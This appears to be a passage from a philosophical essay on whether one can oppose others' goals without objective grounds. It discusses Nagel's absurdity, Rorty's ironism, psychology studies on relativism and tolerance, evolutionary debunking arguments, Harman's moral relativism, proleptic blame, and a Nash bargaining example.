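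Even so, the thought that nothing we care about really matters is hard to give up, and Nagel tries to explain why in *The Absurd* (1971). He first rejects some common reasons for it. People say that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel answers that, if so, nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. People also complain that every justification has to stop somewhere. Nagel thinks that many stop in good places. It is reasonable to take aspirin for a headache or to pull a child's hand away from a hot stove, even without a larger purpose.

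A larger purpose would not necessarily help either. Nagel imagines us discovering that another species is raising us for food. Our lives would then have a purpose, but few of us would find them more meaningful. Even if the purpose were nobler, we could still ask why it mattered.

Nagel's own explanation starts from ordinary absurd situations, which involve a striking mismatch between what someone is trying to do and how things are. For example, a man declares his love over the telephone to what turns out to be a recorded message. Nagel thinks human life as a whole is absurd because of a mismatch within each person. We can't help taking our lives seriously, since we have to choose what to do and some things matter to us more than others. But we can also step back and watch ourselves as we might watch an ant struggling up a heap of sand, and then everything we are serious about looks arbitrary.

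Nagel's argument gives little support to the view that no goal may be opposed. He thinks that when we step back, we find only that our justifications rest on responses we can't defend without relying on them. We don't discover what is truly worth caring about, or that nothing is, and afterwards we go on as before. He compares this to scepticism about the external world. A philosopher may admit that she can't prove she isn't dreaming, and still walk around the table to avoid bumping into it.

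Nagel argues that if there is no reason, from the point of view of eternity, to think that anything matters, then "that doesn't matter either". He concludes that we can live with irony and need neither heroism nor despair. A critic on the blog The Underground Thomist objects that if nothing matters, it can't make any difference whether we live with irony or in despair, and if it does make a difference, then something matters.

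This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to have shown from the outside that irony is the right attitude. Nagel could say that irony is better for us from the inside, where things matter to us. The objection seems stronger against despair, because someone who despairs that nothing matters is upset by that fact, so the fact matters to him.

Others doubt that Nagel has described absurdity at all. In one of his examples, a man's trousers fall down while he is being knighted. *Life Absurd?* calls this ridiculous, not absurd, and contrasts it with Macbeth's description of life as a tale told by an idiot. The tale is absurd because it signifies nothing. The distinction matters to the levelling argument because if life were like the idiot's tale, it might be hard to see the point of going on with any of it, but the man being knighted only needs to pull up his trousers.

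### Standing by convictions one knows to be relative

Nagel was writing about private life, but other philosophers made a similar argument about politics. The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin ended his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) by quoting the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that civilised people, unlike barbarians, realise that their convictions are only relatively valid but still stand by them unflinchingly. Berlin added that wanting more than this may be a deep and incurable need, but that it is dangerous to let the need guide one's conduct.

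The American philosopher Michael Sandel (1984) questioned Berlin's view in his introduction to *Liberalism and Its Critics*, asking, "If one's convictions are only relatively valid, why stand for them unflinchingly?" He also asked how Berlin could give freedom a special place if it was just one of many conflicting values.

Richard Rorty, another American philosopher, answered Sandel in *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989). He says "relatively valid" might mean that a conviction can be justified only to people who already hold certain other beliefs. But then every interesting conviction is relatively valid, and the only exceptions are platitudes and simple truths of arithmetic, which nobody needs courage to stand by. Or the phrase might mark a contrast with convictions that anyone would accept if his reason weren't corrupted by his passions. Rorty thinks this contrast depends on a division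 of the mind into reason and passion that we would do better to drop. On either reading, the word "only" in Sandel's question is unjustified, because an interesting conviction can't have any better kind of validity.

Rorty seems right about "only". His answer fits the way people defend what they care about. If someone had asked a campaigner against slavery why she stood by her conviction, she would have talked about whips and auctions. She wouldn't have mentioned that her conviction was absolutely valid, so it isn't clear why learning that it wasn't should have taken away her reasons. (She might also have worried that she held it only because of her upbringing, but that is a different argument.)

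Rorty does less to answer Sandel's further question about freedom. His ideal character, the liberal ironist, thinks cruelty is the worst thing people do, but knows she might have thought otherwise. A fascist could hold his own views in the same way. In an essay published by Forma de Vida, a critic asks whether Rorty leaves people free to take a fascist stand in public life if they like, and says we need a philosophy that serves us better. Rorty can reply that he would oppose the fascist as firmly as the critic would, but he can't claim support from something the fascist would also have to recognise, which is evidently what the critic wants.

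The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom Voparil (2026) quotes, also objected that if we replace truth with what counts as justified for us, we can no longer explain why anyone should try to reach agreement. Rorty could say that he seeks agreement with strangers because he hates cruelty and would rather persuade people than fight them. That would explain his own efforts, but it wouldn't show that someone without those concerns should do the same, and Rorty never claimed that it would.

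The critic in Forma de Vida also offers a kinder reading of Rorty, on which he was right to worry about the tension between taking our beliefs to be true and knowing that they depend on historical accidents. This is close to Nagel's view, except that Rorty hoped people could get used to the tension without losing their commitments. *Irony's Commitment* is about why Rorty thought irony would serve liberal democracy instead of undermining it, and it distinguishes irony in politics from irony about one's own life. The distinction is useful because a woman might not mind whether her career matters but still firmly oppose torture.

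### Whether relativists are more tolerant or less committed

Psychologists can help answer whether people can hold a conviction firmly while thinking it relative. Their experiments can test the prediction that people who accept relativism will become more tolerant, or care less. The experiments can't show that the levelling argument is valid, because an argument is valid only if its conclusion follows from its premises. Even if every relativist were tolerant, they might all be assuming the missing premise without noticing.

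*Should morality be abolished?* (Wright and Pölzler, 2021) examined the link with tolerance. In the first of its three studies, 159 people recruited online considered fifteen topics, ranging from selling children on the internet to the chemical formula of water. For each topic, they imagined two people from the same culture who disagreed, and said whether only one was right, both were right, both were wrong, or neither was right or wrong. Those who said that only one was right then considered the same disagreement between people from different cultures, and finally between people in worlds where God wills different things. They counted as realists about a topic only if they said that one person was right in all three cases. Participants also answered questions such as whether they would be friends with someone who disagreed with them about the topic.

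Wright and Pölzler found that people were less tolerant of disagreement on topics about which they were realists, and that merely classing a topic as moral didn't have this effect. Earlier studies by Wright and others had suggested the same, but Wright and Pölzler consider those studies' measures of people's views about morality open to objection.

The result fits the prediction, but the details make it less useful to a leveller. Realism was linked to intolerance through how strongly people felt and how many others they thought agreed with them. So a relativist who felt strongly about cruelty might be just as intolerant of it as a realist. The researchers also only measured these attitudes, so they can't tell whether realism makes people intolerant or whether people come to regard as objective whatever they already refuse to tolerate. And being unwilling to befriend someone who thinks selling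 children is fine is not obviously a fault.

Earlier research had found that the same person will treat one moral question as objective and another as relative, and that social influences affect these views. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2024), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, try to explain this by how people judge one another for expressing such views. Their work suggests another reason for caution, because if some people call a question relative to seem tolerant, relativism and tolerance will be correlated even if nobody has inferred one from the other.

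Relativism and tolerance are also easy to confuse in a questionnaire, so Collier-Spruel and colleagues (2019) developed a separate scale for each and tested the scales on more than 3,200 people in nine samples. They found that the two overlap but are distinct. A Society for Personality and Social Psychology blog post about disagreements during the Covid-19 pandemic cites their work and concludes that someone who believes in an objective answer to a moral question isn't automatically intolerant.

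As for commitment, two teams tried to change people's views briefly and see how they behaved. In *Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior*, Rai and Holyoak (2013) had some people read a relativist argument for tolerating female genital mutilation and others an absolutist argument against it. Those who read the relativist argument were more likely to cheat in a raffle than either the absolutist group or a control group. But the relativist argument also defended tolerating something that most of them presumably found horrible, so relativism may not have been the only cause.

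In an experiment reported in *Moral realism as moral motivation* (Young and Durwin, 2012), Durwin collected for a children's charity near subway stations in Boston and spoke to 138 passers-by. He asked one group whether they agreed that some things are just morally right or wrong wherever you come from. He asked a second group whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that no moral question has an absolutely right answer. He asked a third group neither question. People who heard the realist question were twice as likely to donate as people in either other group.

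In a second experiment, 191 people online said how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice. The average was $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after one suggesting that each person must discover his own moral truths, and $6.17 after a control question unrelated to morality. However, the realist group was no more likely to give something. Of its 74 members, 59 would have, compared with 53 of the 59 in the control group.

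Thinking about objective morality may have made people give more, but thinking about relativism, which the anti-realist question prompted, did not make them give significantly less than the control group in either experiment. This conflicts with Rai and Holyoak's result. It is also doubtful that the question changed anyone's beliefs, since nearly everyone said yes to whichever question they got, and some would probably have said yes to both.

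Young and Durwin report that they got the same basic pattern in the street with canvassers who didn't know the hypothesis. No other laboratory seems to have repeated the experiment. Both teams cite a 2008 study in which people cheated less after listing the Ten Commandments. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated that study in 19 laboratories, with 4,674 participants in the main analyses, and could not reproduce the effect (*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, as reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*). The replication didn't test relativism, but it is a reason to doubt that one question from a canvasser can do much to change a person's moral behavior.

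## Whether accidental origins count against one's own goals

A campaigner against slavery may realise that if her father had owned a plantation, she would probably have defended slavery instead. Her goal is then accidental, and opponents can object that she only wants abolition because of how her parents raised her. Evolution seems to make even goals that nearly everyone shares accidental in this way. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) quotes Charles Darwin's suggestion that if humans had evolved to be more like bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

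### When a cause discredits a goal

Written out in full, the argument against the campaigner is this:

1. She wants slavery abolished because of her upbringing.
2. A different upbringing would have given her the opposite goal.
3. Her upbringing would have had the same effect whether or not abolition was worth wanting.
4. So she isn't justified in thinking that abolition is worth wanting.
5. So she should stop wanting it.

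Step 2 proves little. Kahane points out that if Einstein had had more musical talent, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. Nobody would doubt the theory for that reason, because his lack of musical talent only helped put him in a position to examine the evidence. The campaigner's upbringing may likewise have taken her to a slave auction, where she saw what slavery was like.

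Step 3 rules this out with the claim that her upbringing was an "off track" process, Kahane's term for one that doesn't track the truth. The simplest example is flipping a coin to decide what to believe. Someone who learns that he holds a belief only because of a coin toss has no reason to keep it, though it may happen to be true.

The move from step 4 to step 5 is harder to justify. Suppose a man's father taught him that the last train leaves at eleven and to love the local football club. The man then discovers that his father never looked at a timetable and picked the club because he liked its shirts. The man should check the time of the train, but he has nothing similar to check about the club, since he never thought it deserved his support more than other clubs did.

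A goal's origins discredit it only if the goal was meant to fit some truth and its cause had nothing to do with that truth. Kahane thinks people who argue from origins in ethics often overlook this. They assume realism about reasons, so their arguments don't work against someone like Williams. Oddly, a person could therefore protect her moral views from evidence about their origins by giving up realism.

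Even a Humean may have reason to worry about where some of his goals came from. He may find that one of them rests on a lie somebody told him. Or a woman might discover that an advertising campaign made her want an enormous wedding, and give up the idea because she doesn't want advertisers to choose her goals. The reason against the wedding is her own dislike of manipulation, so another woman with the same history who didn't mind the manipulation could reasonably go ahead.

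### Street's dilemma for realists

Realists think that goals should fit an independent truth. The best-known attempt to use the argument from origins against them is Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which sets out in full the evolutionary argument she later used against Blackburn.

Street starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. She thinks our ancestors inherited unreflective tendencies, like a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and not beliefs such as "one ought to help those who help you". The tendencies later shaped people's considered judgments, along with culture and reflection. She admits that the details are speculative, and asks what would follow if the outline were correct. The realist has to say how this influence relates to the independent truths about value, and Street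 argues that both possible answers are bad.

The realist may say that the evolutionary influences on our values have no relation to the independent truths about value. In that case, Sharon Street argues, natural selection has acted on our values as wind and tides act on a boat that is trying to reach Bermuda. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Reflecting on our values would not correct the error, because a consistent set of values can be thoroughly mistaken, a point Street also makes against Blackburn.

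The realist may instead say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truth about value. Parfit suggested that humans were selected for their ability to respond to reasons, much as giraffes were for their long necks. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and finds it a poor one because, as in her reply to Blackburn about the value of survival, she has a simpler explanation that doesn't rely on truths about value. Ancestors who thought they should care for their children looked after them, and so left more descendants. This kind of explanation also accounts for the widespread tendency to think that outsiders matter less, which the realist can hardly explain as a grasp of the truth.

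Street thinks the badness of pain, which may seem to be the realist's safest example, leads to a similar choice. If we define pain as a sensation that people are inclined to avoid, its badness depends partly on that inclination. If we define it some other way, evolution can explain why we think it is bad, since a creature that enjoyed being injured would have few descendants. Parfit already holds that agony is bad because people intensely dislike it, so he could accept the first option. He could add that, whatever anyone thinks, people have reason to avoid sensations they will hate. But Street could still ask how natural selection led us to that independent truth.

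Street herself escapes the dilemma because she thinks the truth about a person's reasons depends on that person's values, wherever they came from. She also says that any scientific explanation of our values, not just a Darwinian one, would raise the problem for realists, provided that the causes were extensive enough and the explanation didn't mention truths about value. An upbringing could raise it too if it had shaped most of what the campaigner cares about.

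### Whether everything can be suspect at once

A realist might reply, much as Blackburn did about happiness, that evolution happened to lead us to the truth. Dworkin thought we could count this as luck. Street objects that the realist relies on the very judgments in question. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, agrees that there is something suspicious about the reply, but argues that Street can't make her own case if nobody may rely on any judgments about value.

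Vavova separates two principles that Street might be using. The first is that people can't rationally keep a belief unless they have good independent reason to think it is true. This is too strict, because we would have to give up everything we have learned by perception, including the theory of evolution. We can check our eyes against our ears, but we can't check all our senses together without relying on any of them. The second is that people can't rationally keep a belief if they have good independent reason to think it is *mistaken*. Vavova compares this to treating beliefs as innocent until proven guilty, and she thinks Street should use only this principle.

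But then Street has to show that evolution has probably misled us, which requires some idea of what is valuable and how it differs from what helped our ancestors reproduce. Most people rely partly on their moral beliefs to tell the two apart. They think, for instance, that racism is wrong even though suspicion of strangers may once have been useful. If they have to set aside every moral belief, they can't appeal to this one, and they can't rule out that evolution led them to value exactly what is valuable.

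Vavova seems right that the argument can't show that all our values are probably mistaken. But this is limited comfort for a realist, who has learned only that she can't estimate the chance that her values are badly wrong, not that the chance is small. Vavova would say that we are no better off with perception, which most people trust anyway.

Vavova concludes that arguments from origins become weaker the more beliefs they challenge. She compares two people who disagree with you about abortion. One agrees with you about almost every other moral question, so her disagreement is a reason to wonder whether you have made a mistake. The other is a psychopath who disagrees with you about every moral question, so his disagreement gives you much less reason to worry.

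By this standard, the campaigner should take her imagined life as a planter's daughter fairly seriously, because that other woman would presumably also love her children and think it wrong to steal. They have enough in common to ask which of them went wrong. But the planter's daughter would have a fortune at stake, and both women know that people readily believe what benefits them financially. So the comparison may well make the campaigner more confident in her goal. She would learn less from the women in Darwin's example, who have so little in common with her.

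### Singer's selective use of the argument

Vavova's rule suggests that an argument from origins should work best against a few selected intuitions. The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have tried to make such an argument. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a man in front of it to save five. Greene suggests that we evolved a strong reaction against killing with our hands but not with a lever, because only the first was possible for our ancestors. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally how long a method of killing has existed, and he concludes that we should distrust the intuition about pushing and accept utilitarianism.

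To be consistent, Greene has to check whether his own view has a better origin, and Kahane doubts that it does. Greene says we neglect distant children only because our ancestors never dealt with anyone so far away. But evolution also explains why we care about nearby children. If this kind of explanation discredits an attitude, we could treat near and distant children consistently by caring about neither. Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone might tell him that his backyard is nothing special and that he should count all the grass in the world, but if counting the grass in his backyard is pointless, so is counting the rest.

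Utilitarians also need to say what makes a life go well. Their usual answer is that pleasure is good and pain is bad, and few, if any, value judgments are easier to explain by natural selection.

Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek reply that concern for everyone equally doesn't help anybody to reproduce, so it must come from reason. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* calls their position unstable. If evolutionary explanations defeat the belief that people have special duties to their families, they can also be used against concern for everyone. And if Singer and de Lazari-Radek can protect their belief by pointing out that people reached it by reasoning, defenders of family duties can do the same.

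Vavova thinks Singer would have a better argument if he dropped evolution and argued directly that there is no relevant difference between pushing a man and pulling a lever. She draws a comparison with studies in which people judging otherwise identical CVs preferred candidates with stereotypically white names. We can see that something is wrong with this preference without knowing where it came from, because we already agree that a name has nothing to do with how well someone will do the job. The objection is that the preference treats equally qualified candidates differently, and it doesn't depend on the preference having arisen by accident. But people agree much less about the trolley. Some think that whoever pushes the man uses him as a tool, while whoever pulls the lever doesn't use the person on the side track that way. Singer would still have to show that this difference is irrelevant.

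### Cohen's choice of graduate school

G. A. Cohen, who invented the idealised Mafioso, found the argument from origins disturbing in his own case. In his essay "Paradoxes of Conviction", he recalls choosing Oxford over Harvard for graduate work in 1961. He later noticed that people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. (An analytic truth, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is supposed to be true just because of what the words mean.) Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction and suspected this was because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

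Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, explains when this should worry someone. She imagines an experiment in which people read some data and become convinced that pets help elderly patients. They then learn that half of them had seen hidden messages designed to make them misread the data. They can't reassure themselves by remembering how convincing the data looked, since it would have looked convincing with or without the messages. They have to judge how likely they are to be mistaken without relying on their belief about pets or their evidence for it. Cohen was in a similar position. He had chosen Oxford mainly because Europe sounded more exciting, and he had no reason to think that it trained philosophers better than Harvard did. Since Oxford and Harvard students still ended up on opposite sides, something other than good arguments was probably influencing them.

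New Left Review reports that Cohen's first example was his Marxist upbringing, and finds it strained to call such beliefs irrational. It objects that few people will regard a belief as irrational because there might be an equally strong case against it that they haven't yet heard. This objection is reasonable for beliefs in general, but Cohen had heard the other side. His problem was that equally able people had also heard both sides and disagreed with him.

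Suppose Cohen had also come to love cricket at Oxford, and would have loved baseball if he had gone to Harvard. That would give him no reason to enjoy cricket less. His desire for equality could be like his belief about analytic truths or like his love of cricket. If he thinks equality is worth wanting regardless of what anyone wants, he should worry that his parents would have passed on their politics to him even if they had been wrong. He has no reason for this worry if he just wants people to be equal, as a Humean would say, because then there is nothing for him to be wrong about.

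### Accidents that still matter

The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different objection to arguments of this kind. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls had called the distribution of natural talents morally arbitrary, since nobody deserves to be born clever. Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that calling a fact "arbitrary" could mean either that there is no moral reason why it should be so or that it has no moral significance, and that the first doesn't imply the second. Each of us exists because one sperm cell fertilised an egg, and that cell was no more deserving than the millions that failed. But a person's rights and her parents' duties to her still depend on that event.

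Nozick's distinction also applies to goals, such as those of the mother who nearly missed the party where she met her son's father. There was no reason she had to have that son, but now that he exists, he gives her reasons to stay up with him when he is ill.

However, the distinction doesn't tell us which accidents matter. Rawls thought that the distribution of talents was neither just nor unjust in itself, and that justice concerns what a society does about it. He never said that accidental facts can't ground anything. The man from Pisa could also use Nozick's point to argue that a person's birthplace might matter even though it is an accident. A critic would then have to argue that birthplace doesn't matter, and the fact that it could have been different doesn't show this.

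### The comparison with induction

Defenders of a goal can also point out that belief is in much the same position. People trust induction, expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Hume noticed that they can't justify this by saying that induction has worked so far, because concluding that it will keep working already relies on induction. An eccentric could always expect the future to differ from the past. If someone told him that his predictions had always failed, he could reply that they were therefore bound to succeed next time, using his rule to support itself just as other people do with induction.

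A critic can't reject final goals merely because they are ungrounded. Induction is ungrounded too, so by the same reasoning he would have to reject it, along with every prediction he relies on. He also couldn't appeal to evolution, since the evidence for it is inductive.

One might object that experience can correct beliefs but not goals. Someone who expects the next tiger to be harmless because all the others were dangerous will soon find out whether he is right, and he doesn't need to trust induction to notice that he is being attacked. Final goals don't seem to face any similar test. A slave-owner may get exactly what he wants and have everything turn out as he expected. People do sometimes achieve an ambition and find it empty, but usually they had wrongly predicted how much they would enjoy it.

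Evolution also explains our inductive habits and our goals differently. Vavova quotes Street's explanation that natural selection favoured inductive habits because they gave creatures at least roughly true beliefs about tigers and much else. The explanation of why parents love their children doesn't require any truth about value. So we have some reason to think that our inductive habits are reliable, if we may use them to study evolution, but no similar reason to think that our goals fit an independent truth.

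But the tiger corrects a prediction, without directly showing that past cases are a *reason* to believe anything about future ones. Street suspects that her dilemma applies to realism about reasons for belief too. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common response that the dilemma must prove too much, because it would be crazy to say that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Vavova adds that Street can't ask people to distrust all their judgments about reasons for belief, because she needs some of those judgments to persuade them. Street could answer that her readers already accept the judgments she needs.

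The comparison with induction therefore only partly helps the realist. She can use it to reject the demand for a justification that presupposes nothing, but she still has to explain why her goals would match the truth about what is worth pursuing when their causes didn't depend on that truth. A Humean doesn't have this problem, because he doesn't claim that his goals match any such truth.

### Who can use the charge consistently

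Someone who calls another person's goal arbitrary needs a sense of "arbitrary" that doesn't apply equally to her own goals. Whether she can find one depends on her other assumptions.

| Sense of "arbitrary" | Who can use the charge without condemning their own goal | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | A realist or Kantian who can give a reason for her own goal and finds none for the other | There are reasons for some final goals, and a goal is defective without one |
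| Accidental | A realist whose own goal has a better history | Both goals are meant to fit an independent truth, and only the causes of her own goal responded to it |
| Uneven | Anyone whose own goal doesn't depend on an irrelevant difference; for a Humean, only if the other person also considers the difference irrelevant | There are facts about which differences matter, or the two people already agree about this one |
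| Not universally persuasive | A Kantian who can show that every agent is committed to her goal | Some goals follow from being an agent at all, and any goal that can't persuade every rational agent is defective |

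## What opposing a goal permits when its holder is not irrational

The doctor in Milan may find she can't call the goal of the man from Pisa arbitrary in any of these senses without condemning her own. She will still want to keep her hospital open. A Humean will say that the conflict between their goals gives her a reason to hinder him, but this doesn't settle how far she may go. She could outvote him or have him locked up. She may also want to tell him he ought to be ashamed, which seems to imply that he had a reason to behave better.

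### From competing to condemning

People often run together several things the doctor might do:

- She competes with him if she applies for a grant that he also wants.
- She resists him if she locks the gates when he comes to close the hospital.
- She coerces him if she has him arrested, or threatens to, so that he gives up.
- She blames him if she tells him that he ought not to have done it and holds it against him.
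- She condemns him if she calls him evil.

Someone who opposes the man's goal can compete with him and resist him without making any claim about his reasons. Threatening him doesn't require assuming that he already has a reason to stop, because the threat gives him one. He doesn't care about patients from Milan, but he does care about staying out of prison, and the police can arrest him whatever he cares about.

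Opposing someone's goal doesn't in itself give a person the right to coerce him. If she values other people's freedom, she will need a much better reason to imprison him than to outvote him. Some people also think that nobody may use force on a person without being able to justify it to him, but a strict version of this principle would forbid Caligula's victims from using force against him if they couldn't justify it to him.

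Blame is harder to separate from claims about reasons. If the man asks why he ought not to have closed the hospital, and she can't name anything he has reason to care about, it isn't clear what she is accusing him of.

### Harman's inner judgments

In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975; Spanish edition *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, 2015), Gilbert Harman argues that some moral judgments about a person make sense only if moral considerations can motivate him. He calls these *inner judgments*. They include judging that someone ought not to have done something, or that it was wrong of him to do it. Calling someone evil, a traitor or an enemy is not an inner judgment.

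Harman imagines intelligent beings from outer space with no concern for human life or happiness. The fact that an action would hurt us gives them no reason to avoid it. He thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to attack us, or that attacking us would be wrong of them. We would instead call them terrible enemies and try to drive them off or even destroy them.

His other main example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who has learned since childhood to respect members of the "family" and despise everyone else. His job is to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Arguing that he shouldn't would only amuse him, unless we pointed out that he might get caught. Harman concludes that it is a mistake to say he ought not to kill Ortcutt, though we can call him a criminal and send the police after him.

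This sounds less strange once Harman separates several meanings of "ought". "They ought not to go around killing people" could mean that we wouldn't expect them to, that it isn't in their interest, or that it is terrible that they do. All of these can be true of the killers. Harman's claim is only about a fourth meaning, that the killers act wrongly given the reasons they have.

Harman also notices that it seems too weak to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews. He thinks this is because we take Hitler to have been beyond the reach of the considerations we would appeal to, not because the crime was so enormous. Stalin murdered millions too, but if we imagine a Stalin who dreaded the killing and went ahead in anguish because he thought the alternative was worse, it doesn't sound odd to say that he ought not to have done it.

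Harman writes the moral "ought" as a relation between four things:

$$\text{Ought}(A, D, C, M)$$

This means roughly that, given considerations $C$ and agent $A$'s motivating attitudes $M$, the best reasons favour his doing $D$. A speaker usually has in mind attitudes that she shares with $A$ and her listeners. Harman suggests that these attitudes are intentions to keep to an agreement, often an unspoken one, on the understanding that others intend to do so too. The "ought" is therefore relative to an agreement, as "large" is relative to a comparison when we call a dog large for a chihuahua.

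Harman assumes without argument that Kant was wrong to think reason alone can motivate people. Korsgaard would say that the killer does have a reason to spare Ortcutt, so the examples won't persuade her.

Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, objects that even a Humean needn't accept Harman's conclusion. He compares the killer with a man whose brain damage prevents him from understanding any moral criticism, so that he can't respond to either "you ought to" or "you ought not to". The killer, however, would understand and probably agree if someone told him, "You ought to kill Ortcutt and get it over with". If that sentence makes sense, its denial should too. Lomasky also imagines a follower of Kant who hates murder but worries that the killer has promised to carry out the contract. There would be a point in telling this person that the killer ought not to do it. Lomasky concludes that telling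 the killer himself that he ought not to do it is usually useless, but not a misuse of language.

Lomasky seems right about this. If he is, the doctor can sincerely say that the man from Pisa ought not to close the hospital, even if nothing he cares about counts against closing it. But she has said only that closing it is morally wrong, and hasn't shown that he has a reason not to. Harman and Lomasky agree that decent people may protect themselves from the killer in either case.

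Harman also claims that when we call someone evil, we imply that the reasons *we* would give against his action weren't reasons for *him*. This is doubtful. Suppose that one torturer feels no pity, and another feels it strongly, knows he should stop and carries on for the money. Many people would call both evil, and some would think the second worse. A safer claim is that calling someone evil doesn't imply anything about what reasons he has.

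### Blame that supplies its own reason

In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, first published in 1989, Williams (2010) restates his view that there are only internal reasons, which depend on a person's motives, and reaches a similar conclusion about blame. If blaming someone implies that he had a reason to act differently, then much blame seems to rest on a mistake, because people rarely check what somebody cares about before they tell him what he ought to have done.

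His answer involves what he calls blame's "proleptic mechanism", where "proleptic" means treating something as already so before it is. Bagley's *Properly Proleptic Blame* explains that the people we blame may become able to recognise and respond to our demands partly because we make them. Tsai's *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame* (2017) examines how this depends on the wish for another person's respect. For example, a man who forgets to collect his friend from hospital may not have given her feelings much thought. But he wants her to think well of him, so her anger can make him take her feelings seriously in future.

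It is less clear that he already had this reason when he forgot. If he didn't, her blame may improve him, but it is inaccurate about the past. Bagley points out that there may be no definite answer. A person can often reason soundly from his present attitudes to several conclusions that give the same consideration different weight. If the man's attitudes left open how much his friend's feelings should count, it isn't simply false that he had enough reason to remember her.

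This makes blame reasonable in most ordinary cases. The man from Pisa might want the doctor's respect, and her blame could then lead him to think about her patients. An ideally coherent Caligula doesn't want anyone's respect, so blaming him would be as useless as arguing with him. His victims would have to protect themselves in some other way, such as by locking a door.

But the doctor should hesitate to treat the man from Pisa like Caligula. Harman observes that people sometimes pretend someone is beyond moral appeal so that nobody will listen to him and others can treat him as an enemy. Parents do the opposite when they talk to small children as if the children already cared about fairness, which may help them start caring.

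### Manipulation and the clash of wills

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought that people who share no reasons can only manipulate each other. His book *After Virtue* (1981) diagnosed modern society as a "culture of emotivism", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. Emotivists hold that moral judgments express the speaker's attitudes and serve to influence other people's. If this is all moral judgments do, each side in a moral dispute can only try to bend the other to its will. *After Virtue, Chapter 3* (2025), a set of reading notes on the book, describes the result as the loss of any distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative relations. It contrasts this with Kant's ideal of not treating people merely as means. One of MacIntyre's examples is the bureaucratic manager, who takes his organisation's ends for granted and considers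 only how to achieve them efficiently.

However, the distinction seems to hold even between people with completely different final goals. Suppose many of the patients in the Milan hospital were born near the Leaning Tower. The doctor could show the man from Pisa their records, and he would have a reason to keep the hospital open. If there were no such patients, she could forge the records. She would be appealing to his goal in both cases, but the true records would help him pursue it, whereas by forging them she would trick him into working against it. So we can tell whether she manipulates him without deciding whether his goal is a good one.

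MacIntyre could reply that the doctor is still using him. If she shows him the true records only because they suit her, she would presumably forge them when they didn't. This would fairly describe the efficient manager, but the doctor may dislike deceiving people and be willing to lose a dispute rather than lie. On a Humean view, though, someone who doesn't mind deceiving people may have no reason to avoid it when he won't be caught. MacIntyre is right that the view can't offer such a person the kind of reason Kant thought everyone had.

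### What a bargain gives each side

Even when neither side can persuade the other, they can look for terms that both prefer to a fight. Suppose the man from Pisa and his followers dispute ten fields with their neighbours. The winner of a fight would take all the fields, but the fighting would ruin two of them. Each side values every field equally, so four fields are worth twice as much to it as two.

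The American mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases in 1950. Each side has a fallback, which is what it can expect if they fail to agree. The two sides should choose the division that maximises the product of what each gains over its fallback. If one side gets $x$ fields and the fallbacks are $d_1$ and $d_2$, they maximise

$$(x-d_1)(10-x-d_2)$$

If each side has an equal chance of winning, it can expect half of the eight remaining fields, so both fallbacks are 4. The product is then $(x-4)(6-x)$, which is greatest when $x=5$. Each side should take five fields, one more than it could expect from fighting.

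Now suppose one side would win 80 per cent of the time. Its fallback is $0.8\times 8=6.4$ fields, and the other side's is $0.2\times 8=1.6$. The product $(x-6.4)(8.4-x)$ is greatest when $x=7.4$, so the stronger side gets 7.4 fields and the weaker side 2.6. Each again gains one field over its fallback, which is half of what the fight would have destroyed.

So MacIntyre's clash of wills needn't end in a fight, and neither side has to deceive the other or accept its values. But the weaker side gets only what its power can secure, which is its expected winnings from a fight plus a share of what both sides save by avoiding one. In a later note, Harman describes Martians who don't care about human beings and are invulnerable to our weapons. If they could also take the fields without ruining any, the fallbacks would be 10 for the Martians and 0 for the humans, so there would be nothing to gain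 from an agreement and the humans would get nothing.

Harman thinks that such bargaining has shaped ordinary morality. Most people believe that a doctor may not cut up one patient and use his organs to save five others, because harming someone is worse than failing to help. Harman explains that everyone would benefit from a rule against harming each other, but the rich and strong would lose from a strong rule requiring everyone to help those in need. People therefore settled on a strong rule against harm and a weaker one about help.

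Lomasky doubts that everyone would agree even to the rule against harm. He borrows an objection from the philosopher Christopher New, who imagines one man who is strong but poor and another who is weak but rich. The strong man has little to fear from the rich man and could take his money. The example of the fields suggests that the strong man might still agree to peace if he stood to lose much in a fight, but he would want payment. The rich man would then be buying protection from him, which is very different from a rule that everyone should leave everyone else alone.

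Harman accepts some uncomfortable consequences of his view. He imagines a society with hereditary slavery, where no value that the owners and slaves share counts against the practice. He says we can call this society unjust, but it would be out of place to tell the owners that it was wrong of them to own slaves. Unlike animals, however, the slaves can threaten to rebel and so give the owners a reason to accept a new agreement that includes them.

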